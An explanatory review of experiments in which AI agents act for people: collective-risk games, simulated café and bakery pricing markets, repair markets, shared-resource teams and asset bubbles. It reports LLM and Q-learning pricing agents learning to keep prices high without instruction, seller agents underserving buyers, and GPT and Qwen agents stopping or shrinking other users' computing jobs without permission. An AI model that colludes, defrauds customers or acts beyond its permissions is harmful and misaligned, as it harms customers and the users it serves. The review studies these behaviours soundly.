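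Eight of 12 groups (67%) reached the target when people played for themselves. When participants chose one of five ready-made agents, 13 of 15 groups succeeded, and when they set an agent's rules themselves, seven of eight did. The combined success rate with agents was 87%. With so few groups, a difference at least this large in the agents' favour would arise by chance about one time in six if agents had no effect. The human-only groups also came from an earlier experiment.

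Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment. A player who sees others paying nothing may get angry and stop paying, but she can't stop once an agent is playing for her. Their agents were fixed rules, such as "always pay 2", so the experiment tested commitment more than artificial intelligence.

A larger experiment found that commitment can also do harm. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if it fell short. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with 42 of the 71 groups that programmed agents. Groups with and without agents succeeded at about the same rate when players could pay only 0, 2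 or 4. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4, the groups without agents succeeded 91% of the time and those with agents about half the time.

Delegators paid in at least as much on average as people who played for themselves, and significantly more when they had only three amounts to choose from. But their groups' totals varied more. People who see 76 units in the fund before the last round can pay the missing four, whereas agents keep following the rules they started with. If totals are spread evenly above and below the target, half the groups will miss it, some by very little.

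Delegation slowed correction within a game but may have helped people correct course between games. When the researchers unexpectedly offered a second game, members of failed groups who could reprogram their agents raised their contributions substantially. Among groups without agents, those that had failed the first time tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded. Agents programmed to make up a shortfall in the last round might have prevented many of the failures.

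*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared delegation with direct play in an evolutionary model with no human participants. Each of 100 simulated players follows one of five simple strategies, and the more successful strategies spread as players copy them. Players who act for themselves can make a mistake in any round, while those who delegate can make one only beforehand, when they choose or program an agent that then carries out its strategy perfectly.

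With a 10% chance of error at each step, someone who plays directly has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten rounds. Someone who picks a ready-made agent has a 10% chance of picking the wrong one, but that mistake lasts the whole game. In the model, groups that picked ready-made agents succeeded more often than groups that played directly at error rates up to about 45%. For groups that programmed their own agents, the limit was about 16%.

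The model may explain the 2022 results but is not further evidence for them. It treats people's mistakes during a game as random and leaves out their ability to notice a shortfall and make up for it, which was a large advantage in the experiment with 460 people.

### The wish to stay in control

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 44% of the chip traders chose the adviser as the assistant they would use again, although it had hardly helped them. Only 19% chose the delegate, fewer than the 21% who wanted no assistant. Many participants said they liked having control. Some may also have doubted the delegate's ability, since the researchers deliberately didn't tell them how well it played.

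People seem to dislike giving up a decision to anyone, so distrust of AI is probably not the main reason they delegate too little. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran paid experiments on hiring and forecasting in which the same participants could delegate to an AI agent or a human one. Participants used both too little, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

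A rough calculation from the average bonus of $4.50 suggests that access to the delegate was worth about 60 cents more per game than access to the adviser. Someone may reasonably give up that much to keep control and play the game herself. The same preference is harder to defend when a merchant is buying stock for a whole chain with her employer's money.

Unequal earnings may also put people off delegating. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most participants in the 2022 collective-risk experiment said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. It suggests that this may be because players' earnings had differed so much.

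People are more willing to adopt software when they can override it. In the pricing experiment, the right to override raised average adoption from 53% to 82%, but the overrides then removed most of the benefit to sellers. Firms face the same trade-off when they want reluctant staff to accept a program. Limiting the number of overrides, as the vending-machine operator did, might preserve some of the added adoption and some of the software's benefit.

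*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, found a similar preference across everyday tasks. Many respondents were happy for an AI agent to do most of the work, but wanted to supervise it or have the final say. They favoured more automation when they expected it to save them money, and less when they thought it would make their lives less fulfilling. They were judging imagined scenarios, so their answers don't show how much they would pay to keep control.

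### What people expect an agent to choose

People can also delegate too much, because they misjudge what the agent will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had participants make nine economic choices, such as how much to invest in a risky asset or share with someone else. The participants then earned money for predicting what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf.

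In every problem, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected the model to choose much as they had, so someone who invested cautiously would tend to expect it to do the same. Those with more experience of generative AI predicted no better. Newer models may choose differently from GPT-4o, but that won't help users who assume that any model shares their tastes.

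He and colleagues used a theoretical model, rather than letting participants delegate, to work out what happens when people overestimate how closely an AI system matches their wishes. They found that an improvement in the AI can leave such users worse off. Suppose a shopkeeper orders ice cream by habit and is typically 10 boxes off her ideal order. Studying the weather and past sales isn't worth her time. An AI system would be off by 13 boxes, but she overestimates how closely it matches her wishes and expects it to be off by 20% less, or 10.4. Because that is still more than 10, she keeps ordering by habit.

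An update then reduces the system's typical miss to 12 boxes. She now expects a miss of 9.6, so she lets the system place the order and does worse than before. If she had predicted the system's choices accurately, she would have kept ordering by habit. Before delegating, she could ask the system what it would have ordered on past days and compare its answers with what she would have wanted.

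## Simulated product markets: agents that set prices

In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, people repeatedly undermined a pricing algorithm that had learned to keep prices high, so customers paid less. In simulations, researchers write the rules of a market, let programs instead of people set every price, and run the market many times.

Researchers invent the customers in these simulations, so they know how much each seller would sell at any price and can calculate what competing sellers should charge. Economists studying real markets can only estimate this. However, the results may not hold for real customers. A simulation can show that software is able to keep prices high, and often why, but not how many real sellers use software that does so.

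### Two cafés and 100 customers

Most of these studies use the same market. Suppose two cafés face each other across a street, a cup of coffee costs either of them £1 to make, and 100 people walk past each day. Every morning both cafés choose a price at the same moment. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first café's share of the 100 people is:

share = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

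The 2 is roughly what a cup is worth to a customer, and the final 1 represents people who buy nothing. The 0.25 sets how loyal customers are, and with a smaller number, more of them would switch sellers to save a few pence.

| Prices | Cups sold | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge £1.47 | 47 each | £22.17 each |
| Both charge £1.70 | 43 each | £30.42 each |
| Both charge £1.93 | 36 each | £33.75 each |
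| One charges £1.66, the other £1.93 | 63 and 21 | £41.35 and £19.78 |

£1.47 is the competitive price. When both cafés charge it, neither can earn more by changing its own price. £1.93 is the monopoly price, which someone who owned both cafés would choose. Researchers usually report how much of the extra profit between these two points the sellers capture:

share captured = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

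At £1.70, the price is only halfway up, but the cafés already capture 71% of the extra profit. The measure can also be misleading, because if both charged £2.60, they would lose so many customers that the share would be negative despite the very high price.

The last row of the table shows why high prices are hard to sustain. A café that cuts its price from £1.93 to £1.66 gains £7.60 that day. But if its rival responds the next morning and both charge £1.47, each earns £11.58 less that day than before the cut. Even a one-day price war loses the café more than it gained, so the cut is a mistake if the café expects one.

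### Programs that learned to punish

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put Q-learning programs in this market. The programs had no instruction to collude, no way to communicate and no information about customers. They consistently learned to charge prices somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive one.

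Each program's Q-learning table holds an estimate of the value of charging each possible price in each situation. A situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged recently, so a program can learn to respond differently after a rival undercuts it. After each round, the program moves its estimate for the price it just charged in that situation a fraction α of the way towards that round's profit plus γ times the highest estimate for the next situation.

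Suppose both cafés charge £1.93, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. If prices stay there, the program earns £33.75 a day, which is worth £675 in total because each day counts 5% less than the one before. The program's table values undercutting at £690, so it cuts its price to £1.66 and earns £41.35 that day. But the rival usually responds to a cut with low prices, so the highest estimate for the next situation is only £600. The estimate for undercutting falls to 0.9 × 690 + 0.1 × (41.35 + 0.95 × 600), or about £682. After two more such attempts it is about £669, which is less than the £675 for keeping the price at £1.93.

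The rival learns in the same way when to cut its own price. After a price cut in the simulations, prices stayed low for a limited period and then gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues consider this pattern essential to their case, because high prices alone might mean only that the programs haven't learned to compete. They point to earlier simulations of Q-learning sellers, in which programs with no memory of past rounds restricted output even more than programs with a memory. Programs without a memory couldn't have punished a rival for cutting its price, so their high prices were probably a failure to learn.

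An obvious objection is that the programs take far too long to learn, typically hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price a day, 300,000 rounds would take over 800 years, and at one price a minute about seven months. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier than that, but they accept that the time scale is an open issue. While a program is still learning, its seller also loses money on random experiments, and competitors can exploit it.

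### Language models as sellers

LLMs don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had LLM agents set prices in the same two-seller market. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its cost, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and chose a price. Neither agent was told that its competitor was a computer. A revision dated August 2026 added results from newer models.

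The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4, which had done best in a test with only one seller. Fish and colleagues told all agents in plain English to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt repeated that agents should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and reminded agents that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each prompt.

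Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. With the undercutting prompt, agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods and captured just over half of the extra profit available above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, they charged much more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and total profits came close to the maximum. When Fish and colleagues tried the profit prompt on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79. If two sellers both charge 1.79, they capture almost 90% of the extra profit.

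To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Notes written by a language model may reveal little about how it chooses, so the researchers tested the connection. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 4p in the café example. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by about the same amount.

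Erasing the agent's other notes could also have affected the price, but both replacements did this, so the 8p difference between them must come from the inserted sentences. The notes therefore influence prices, but fear of price wars probably explains only part of the markup, since even agents with the undercutting prompt charged 22p more than the competitive price.

In practice, the agents punished price cuts only mildly. After a rival cut its price by 10p, an agent with the profit prompt typically cut its own by about 1p in the next period, and an agent with the undercutting prompt cut its own by about 0.2p. The agents seem to have overestimated the risk of a price war.

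### Markets with different models

Sellers in a real market would probably buy their software from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested combinations of the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers, with the models' reasoning turned down as far as possible. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

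| Sellers | Average price | Extra profit captured | Customers' gain from competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 32% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 69% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

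(In the last column, 0% means that customers did as badly as at the monopoly price and 100% that they did as well as at the competitive price.)

Across all combinations, mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets 40%, a difference small enough to be chance, so mixing models did not clearly make coordination harder. Which models took part mattered more. Gemini sellers opened at a price of 3.00 in every run and Claude sellers at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then nearly stopped reacting to rivals, so prices tended to stay at the level they had reached. Markets with two Gemini sellers therefore started at higher prices and usually kept them higher to the end.

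The sellers who led prices up gained less than those who followed. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Because of that small gap, the DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the extra profit each could have made, against 59% for the Gemini sellers. Leading was still better than competing, since 59% is more than twice what DeepSeek sellers captured when all the sellers were DeepSeek.

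Volatility depended largely on whether GPT was among the sellers. Only 11 of 100 runs that included GPT sellers settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of 120 without them. GPT sellers kept moving their prices a little towards their rivals' latest prices, their rivals reacted, and in many runs prices across the market drifted above the monopoly level. In the market with four GPT sellers, customers therefore did slightly worse than under a monopoly, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

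Lee's individual comparisons of two-model markets with single-model ones are weak because they have only 20 runs each, and none is significant after correction for the number of tests. The differences between the four models in single-model markets are much clearer, but Lee acknowledges that they will soon be out of date because companies replace these models every few months.

Lee's results also cast doubt on whether all of this counts as collusion in the sense Calvano and colleagues use. After period 30, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices in the period after a new undercut only about one time in five. If three sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, that seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and much of the time nobody would have responded immediately. A more capable model might take the profit these models passed up, which would lower prices, or it might work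 out that lasting high prices are worth more and learn to defend them. GPT-5.2's high prices with full reasoning suggest that better models won't necessarily compete harder.

### High prices from misread demand

Sellers can also end up with high prices because their software uses an inaccurate model of customer demand. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study a simple method that they consider closer than Q-learning to what firms use. After each period, the program uses past sales to estimate how demand depends on its own price, ignoring competitors' prices, and then sets the price that looks most profitable.

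Suppose two bakeries have no costs and each sells this many loaves a day:

sales = 120 − 40 × own price + 20 × rival's price

At the competitive price of £2, each bakery sells 80 loaves and takes £160. At the monopoly price of £3, each sells 60 and takes £180. A bakery that raises its price by 10p alone loses four sales, but if both raise their prices by 10p, each loses only two. A program that has only its own bakery's records can't tell these cases apart. If the two prices have always moved together, it estimates that each extra 10p loses two sales, and it recommends £3. If the rival's price has moved in the same direction but half as far, and both prices have averaged £2, it recommends £2.33.

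The programs' prices can move together without coordination. Baek and colleagues let each seller start by setting random prices independently. If both bakeries start well below £2, both programs calculate that they should charge more, and they raise their prices over the same weeks. In the programs' records, those increases make customers look less sensitive to price, which leads to further increases.

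Baek and colleagues prove that this can raise prices all the way to the monopoly level. If the sellers start from the same average price and vary it only slightly, they eventually reach the monopoly price whenever that average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price. If they start between the two, they stay roughly where they are. With two sellers who may start from different averages, prices always end up too high for at least a quarter of the possible starting points. In simulations based on estimates of demand for flats in Greater Boston, prices rose above the competitive level fairly quickly. These results don't show whether real rents have risen for this reason.

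In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) reply that such high prices are not robust. If sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, the random changes break the link between their prices, and the market converges on the competitive price. If they experiment less and less, prices depend on luck and can end up anywhere from nearly competitive to nearly monopolistic. More importantly, a seller whose program takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one whose program ignores them. Every seller therefore has a reason to switch, and once all have switched, prices are competitive.

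The two results are compatible, because Baek and colleagues assume that deliberate experimenting stops. The argument about switching is persuasive where rivals' prices are easy to see, as on a shopping website, but weaker where collecting them is expensive or sellers negotiate prices in private. If that argument is right, a ban on using rivals' prices in pricing software could backfire by forcing sellers to use the method that misestimates demand. But Q-learning programs need rivals' prices to punish undercutting, so the same ban would make that kind of collusion harder. To predict the ban's effect, a regulator would have to know which kind of software sellers were using.

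### Ways to bring prices down

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, first repeated the two-seller LLM experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and then tried three interventions. These are the results for agents with the profit prompt:

| Intervention | Average price | Position between competitive (0%) and monopoly price (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% |
| Warning in the prompt that someone monitors the market | 1.58 | 24% |
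| Expected damages taken from profits | 1.51 | 8% |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −37% |

To simulate damages, Garra lowered the profit that each agent saw by the chance of detection times the amount it had overcharged so far. If a café had overcharged its customers by £40 in total and the chance of detection that day was 5%, its agent would see £2 less profit. The agents didn't know the formula, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They just found that high prices earned them less profit. The deductions had a large effect even though they came to only about 5% of profits.

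However, this remedy requires knowing the competitive price, because the overcharge is the actual price minus the competitive one. Garra could calculate the competitive price from the demand formula, but a real competition authority would have to estimate it and defend the estimate in court.

The third seller chose prices at random around 1.47, without trying to undercut anyone. Adding it lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, and the two LLM agents priced below that. Part of this effect comes from the added competition, and a regulator can't easily order a new café to open. Each figure in the table also comes from only seven runs.

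In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reduce collusion between pairs of LLM agents that choose how much of several products to sell. Collusion here means dividing the market, with each seller leaving some products to the other. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. A public rulebook with penalties, enforced by a separate program based on market outcomes, cut severe collusion from 45 of 90 runs (50%) to five (5.6%).

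In both studies, changing which behavior was profitable worked better than telling the agents what not to do. The warning in the prompt lowered prices in Garra's experiment, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price, so a shop owner can't assume that an agent told "don't collude" will price competitively. Asking the agent isn't a reliable check either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT with GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it wouldn't.

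### How robust the results are

The prices LLMs set depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Garra found that DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt but in only 29% with the undercutting prompt, where the average price was slightly below the competitive level. A critic could conclude that the high prices in the GPT-4 experiment were partly due to how its prompts happened to be worded.

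The sensitivity is also part of the problem, since an owner can't easily predict what an instruction will do. Fish and colleagues added a line to the undercutting prompt saying that profit now is always better than profit later. Sellers who care less about the future should be more tempted to undercut, but the average price hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. Mentioning the future may have made the agents think about it more.

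Competition between owners might erode high prices. When an agent with the profit prompt competed against one with the undercutting prompt, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more. An owner who noticed this would switch to the undercutting prompt, and the rival might do the same. Prices would then fall, but in the GPT-4 experiment they would still have been well above the competitive level if both sellers had used that prompt.

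The choice of algorithm matters as much as the wording of the prompt. Baek and colleagues cite a proof that one class of simple learning algorithms always settles on competitive prices. A finding about Q-learning or GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about pricing software in general, and a firm that wants to avoid collusion may be able to choose software that avoids it.

The markets are also far simpler than a real street of cafés. Researchers have added random demand, products of unequal quality and a third or fourth seller, and prices have mostly stayed high, though Q-learning programs collude less as the number of sellers grows. But in the café market and its variants, each seller offers only one product, and customers can't stock up when it is cheap. Apart from Garra's random seller, no newcomer enters to take advantage of high prices, whereas in many real markets newcomers eventually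 bring them down.

Most of the pricing studies compare software with sellers who charge the competitive price, but in a real shop a person would otherwise set the price, and people collude too. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, pairs without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high. Some of the extra profit that researchers attribute to software might therefore exist without it when there are only two sellers. Software may make a bigger difference in markets with more sellers. Lee notes that people in laboratory experiments have found it harder to sustain collusion as the number of sellers grows, yet four Claude sellers still captured 79% of the extra profit.

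### Sellers who know more than buyers

A seller's agent can exploit the buyer's lack of information as well as price. For example, a garage knows whether a broken-down car needs a big repair or a small one, but the driver usually doesn't. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers.

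In their market, half the problems are big and half are small. A small repair costs the garage £2 (the amounts are really points) and fixes only small problems. A big repair costs it £6 and fixes both. A working car is worth £10 to the driver. Suppose the driver can see which repair the garage did, and one garage charges £3 for a small repair and £7 for a big one. It earns £1 either way, so it has no reason to lie. Another garage charges £3 and £6. It earns £1 on small repairs and nothing on big ones, so it does better to carry out the small repair every time and leave half the cars broken. A driver gains £5 on average at the first garage and £2 at the second, even though the second charges less for a big repair.

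The buyers' agents mostly missed this, looking at how low the prices were and ignoring the incentives they gave sellers. When buyers and sellers met only once, most buyers stayed away unless sellers were liable for fixing the problem or were instructed to value everyone's total gain. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part, but sellers not instructed to care about others kept cheating them. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had used before made little consistent difference.

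Compared with people in earlier experiments, the agents traded more and at lower prices, but fewer sellers got most of the business. Protections that help human buyers, such as reputation and being able to see which repair the garage did, worked less reliably. When Erlei and Meub instructed the sellers' agents to dislike unequal outcomes, fraud by underserving customers nearly disappeared, though unnecessary big repairs became more common. This is encouraging about what the technology can do. But unlike liability rules, this approach depends on the garage owner's goodwill, and an owner who profits from cheating has no obvious reason to give an agent that instruction.

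### An agent for each user

Agents can also leave one another worse off when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team of agents, each acting for one user, with a single coordinator acting for all the users. The users shared a scarce resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Nobody set prices, but customers' agents could face a similar problem when many of them want the same delivery slots.

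The separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when they could message each other. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, which usually raised the group's score at those users' expense.

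In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, where a user might ask to pay a larger share of the cost. Another agent almost always sent this request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases the ordering agent committed before the message arrived. Messages weren't always useful either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for those that could, possibly because both groups could already use shared patient notes.

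Fairly simple changes helped. When software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the group bookings that had failed with Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 46% when they were retried without this change. In the clinic, clear instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Much of the gap therefore comes from missing rules and poor timing. Designers can fix these problems when one organisation runs the system, but agents from different companies that meet in an open market may have no such organisation.

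### Good for the owner, bad for the customer

A coordinator that plans for everyone benefits patients who share a clinic, but between two cafés it would be a cartel. When both cafés charge £1.93 instead of £1.47, they gain about £23 a day between them, and their customers lose about £39. The £16 difference is value lost because people buy less coffee at the higher price.

The two owners would still be right to think their agents had made good decisions, because the goal was profit and the GPT-4 agents with the profit prompt earned more against each other than those with the undercutting prompt. A software company that tested its pricing agents against copies of themselves and kept the most profitable version could end up selecting for high prices without anyone intending to collude. To find out whether this had happened, it would also have to measure what customers paid and how many didn't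 buy.

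## Simulated asset markets: agents that trade

Unlike a cup of coffee, a share can be resold after it is bought, so a trader may pay more than it is worth because she expects the next buyer to pay even more. When many traders do this, they can create a bubble, in which the price stays far above the asset's value for a long time. In real markets nobody knows the value exactly, and economists still argue about whether particular booms were bubbles. In a laboratory market, researchers set the value, so they can measure how far the price strays from it.

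### A share worth 14

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used one of the standard designs. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 rounds, cash earns 5% interest and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability. After the last round, the researchers buy back every share for 14. A share pays 0.7 a round on average, which is exactly the interest on 14 units of cash, so its value never changes:

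value = average dividend / interest rate = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14

Paying more can still make sense for a while. A trader who buys at 20 and sells a round later at 24 gains 4 on the price and 0.7 in dividends but gives up 1 in interest, so she ends up 3.7 ahead. But whoever holds the share after the last round gets only 14.

People are bad at pricing assets in these markets. Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with students and staff at Caltech and participants recruited online. The average price across these markets had a mean squared error of 430, so it was typically about 21 units away from the asset's value of 14. Prices in the individual markets must have been at least that far off on average, because averaging across markets cancels some of the errors.

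An older experiment by Cars Hommes and co-authors had a similar result. In each market, six people forecast the price of an asset worth 60, and their average forecast determined the price. Five of the six markets produced bubbles, and prices peaked at about 13 times the asset's value on average. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment as its human baseline.

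### The same models in two experiments

Henning and colleagues then had 20 copies of one language model trade with each other, in three markets for each of six models. They concluded that LLMs trade much closer to the asset's value than people do. Fourteen months later, Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same market with 14 models and reported bubbles and familiar human biases. The table gives the typical distance of the price from 14, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error:

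| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Most accurate model | 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.03 (DeepSeek V3) |
| Least accurate model | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| People | 20.7 | not tested |

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Even the least accurate model in the second study was about half as far from the value as the people in the first, and six of the 14 models were typically off by 0.6 or less. The comparison with people is rough, though, because the second study's markets lasted 20 rounds instead of 30. Interest and dividends raise the cash per share from 25 at the start to about 90 after 20 rounds and 155 after 30, so people in the longer game had more money to bid with.

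The two studies' results conflict for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did much worse in the second study. That study's shorter game explains little of the difference. If the game had lasted 30 rounds instead of 20, with no mispricing in the last 10, Claude's mean squared error would have been about 12 instead of 18, still more than 20 times what Henning and colleagues found. A lack of information doesn't explain the difference either, because Ouyang and Sui told the agents that the share was always worth exactly 14, while the agents in the first study had to work that out.

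A more likely explanation is the difference in instructions. The first study's instructions included two warnings that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might pay back only 14. The second study's main prompt had no such warning. It also included prices from only the last three rounds, which may have drawn the agents' attention to the trend. The first study only allowed orders within 20% of the latest price, which slows a bubble, but people traded under the same limit and still produced large bubbles.

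Chance may also have played a part, because three markets per model is very few. When Henning and colleagues put all six models in the same market, prices stayed near the asset's value in two of three runs and formed a bubble in the other. If a model produced bubbles in a third of its markets, three runs would show no bubble about 30% of the time. Companies also update models without renaming them, so the same name can refer to different versions. Running both sets of instructions many times on the same version of a model would settle the question.

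### Selling winners and following trends

Investors often sell too early when shares have gained value and hold on to shares that have lost value, a pattern called the disposition effect. Ouyang and Sui found that their agents were about four percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average they had paid.

This is weak evidence of a bias, because Ouyang and Sui counted each agent's initial shares as bought at 14. An agent that hadn't bought any more therefore showed a gain whenever the price was above 14, and selling above 14 is the right decision for anyone who would otherwise hold to the end. The effect remained after they allowed for the agents' own price forecasts, but when the price is too high or too low, the forecasts can be too.

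The evidence that agents extrapolate from past prices is better. When the price had risen by 10% in the latest round, agents forecast about four percentage points more growth over the next ten rounds. They knew that the value was fixed, so a rise above 14 should have made them expect a fall over that period. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Private investors often don't trade on a bad forecast, while an agent places the order in the same round. During bubbles, agents more often wrote in their notes that the share was overpriced and that they planned to sell it to a later buyer.

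Ouyang and Sui then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged 20 habits of thought, one at a time. Without these instructions the average price was 17.0. Encouraging agents to believe in a new era for the asset raised it to 22.5, and encouraging them to chase momentum raised it to 22.3. Discouraging extrapolation lowered it to 14.7. Of the 20 discouraging instructions, eight clearly lowered the price. Oddly, encouraging loss aversion, which is itself a human bias, brought the average to 14.1, closer to the value than any of the discouraging instructions did. (An average near 14 can still hide swings in both directions.)

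A short instruction can therefore shrink a bubble, and Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions. But every agent in the experiment received the same instruction. In a real market, an owner controls only her own agent, and if it sells at 15, it misses the gains if the others push the price to 25. She may prefer an agent that buys during the bubble and tries to sell before prices fall.

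### Calm models in mixed company

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in the forecasting market that Hommes and co-authors had used with people. Six agents forecast the next price, and a formula sets the current one:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 0.05 is the interest rate. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 200, the price is about 193, so even a very high forecast is nearly right if every agent shares it.

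Five of the models produced bubbles, four of them in every run. Three kept the price at or very close to 60. The other seven avoided bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues argue that bubbles come from models of middling ability, because weak models don't project a trend strongly enough to create a bubble and strong models work out the asset's value. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning switched on and none with it off. OpenAI's o3 fits this account less well, since it was among the stronger models and produced a bubble in all six runs.

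How a market of identical agents behaves is a poor guide to how a mixed one will. When Saxena and colleagues had six different models trade together, bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles in single-model markets. Some of the mixed-market bubbles formed after 25 calm rounds, so a short trial could have missed them.

The calm models had changed their behaviour, and so did a single Gemini-3-Flash agent in another test, where it joined five Qwen3-14B agents. It began by forecasting 60, but when the price moved away from 60 and its forecasts missed, it started to predict what the others would forecast. It earned 536 a round, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini in the same position switched more cautiously and dampened the swings, but earned only 320. An owner would therefore choose Gemini, even though GPT-5 Mini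 was better for market stability.

### Whether prices collect what traders know

A market price should also respond to news and combine facts that are scattered among traders. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), an asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and prices followed it more closely as LLMs replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) compares LLMs with people, who are harder to beat than random traders, in an auction where buyers and sellers both post prices. Prices settled at the competitive level less reliably when the traders were LLMs than when they were people.

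Combining scattered facts is harder, because each trader has to infer what the others know from their trades. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested this in 1,772 small prediction markets. Three agents traded a security that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. Each agent had part of the information, and together they had enough to know the answer. In theory, perfectly rational traders would reach the right price at all four levels of difficulty.

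At the easiest level, an agent needs to infer what one other agent knows. The hardest level is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle. Each of three players can see the other two players' faces but not her own, and they all hear that at least one face is dirty. A player who sees two clean faces knows at once that hers is dirty. If nobody speaks up, a player who sees one dirty face can infer that hers is dirty too. If there is still silence, all three faces must be dirty. In the market, agents have to draw such inferences from trades.

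| Difficulty | Price of the correct answer in the median market |
|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 |
| Medium | almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.5 |

A price of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The median also doesn't reflect how bad the worst markets were. About a fifth were so far off that the average was very poor. Teams of more capable models had fewer of these large misses, but their typical market was not clearly better.

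Galanis ran the experiment again in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models reached the right price more often at the three easier levels, but not at the hardest. At the hardest level, prices stayed near 0.5 instead of moving close to the wrong answer, as they had before. This is useful progress because a firm that sees 0.5 knows it needs other evidence, while a price of 0.02 for something true would mislead it.

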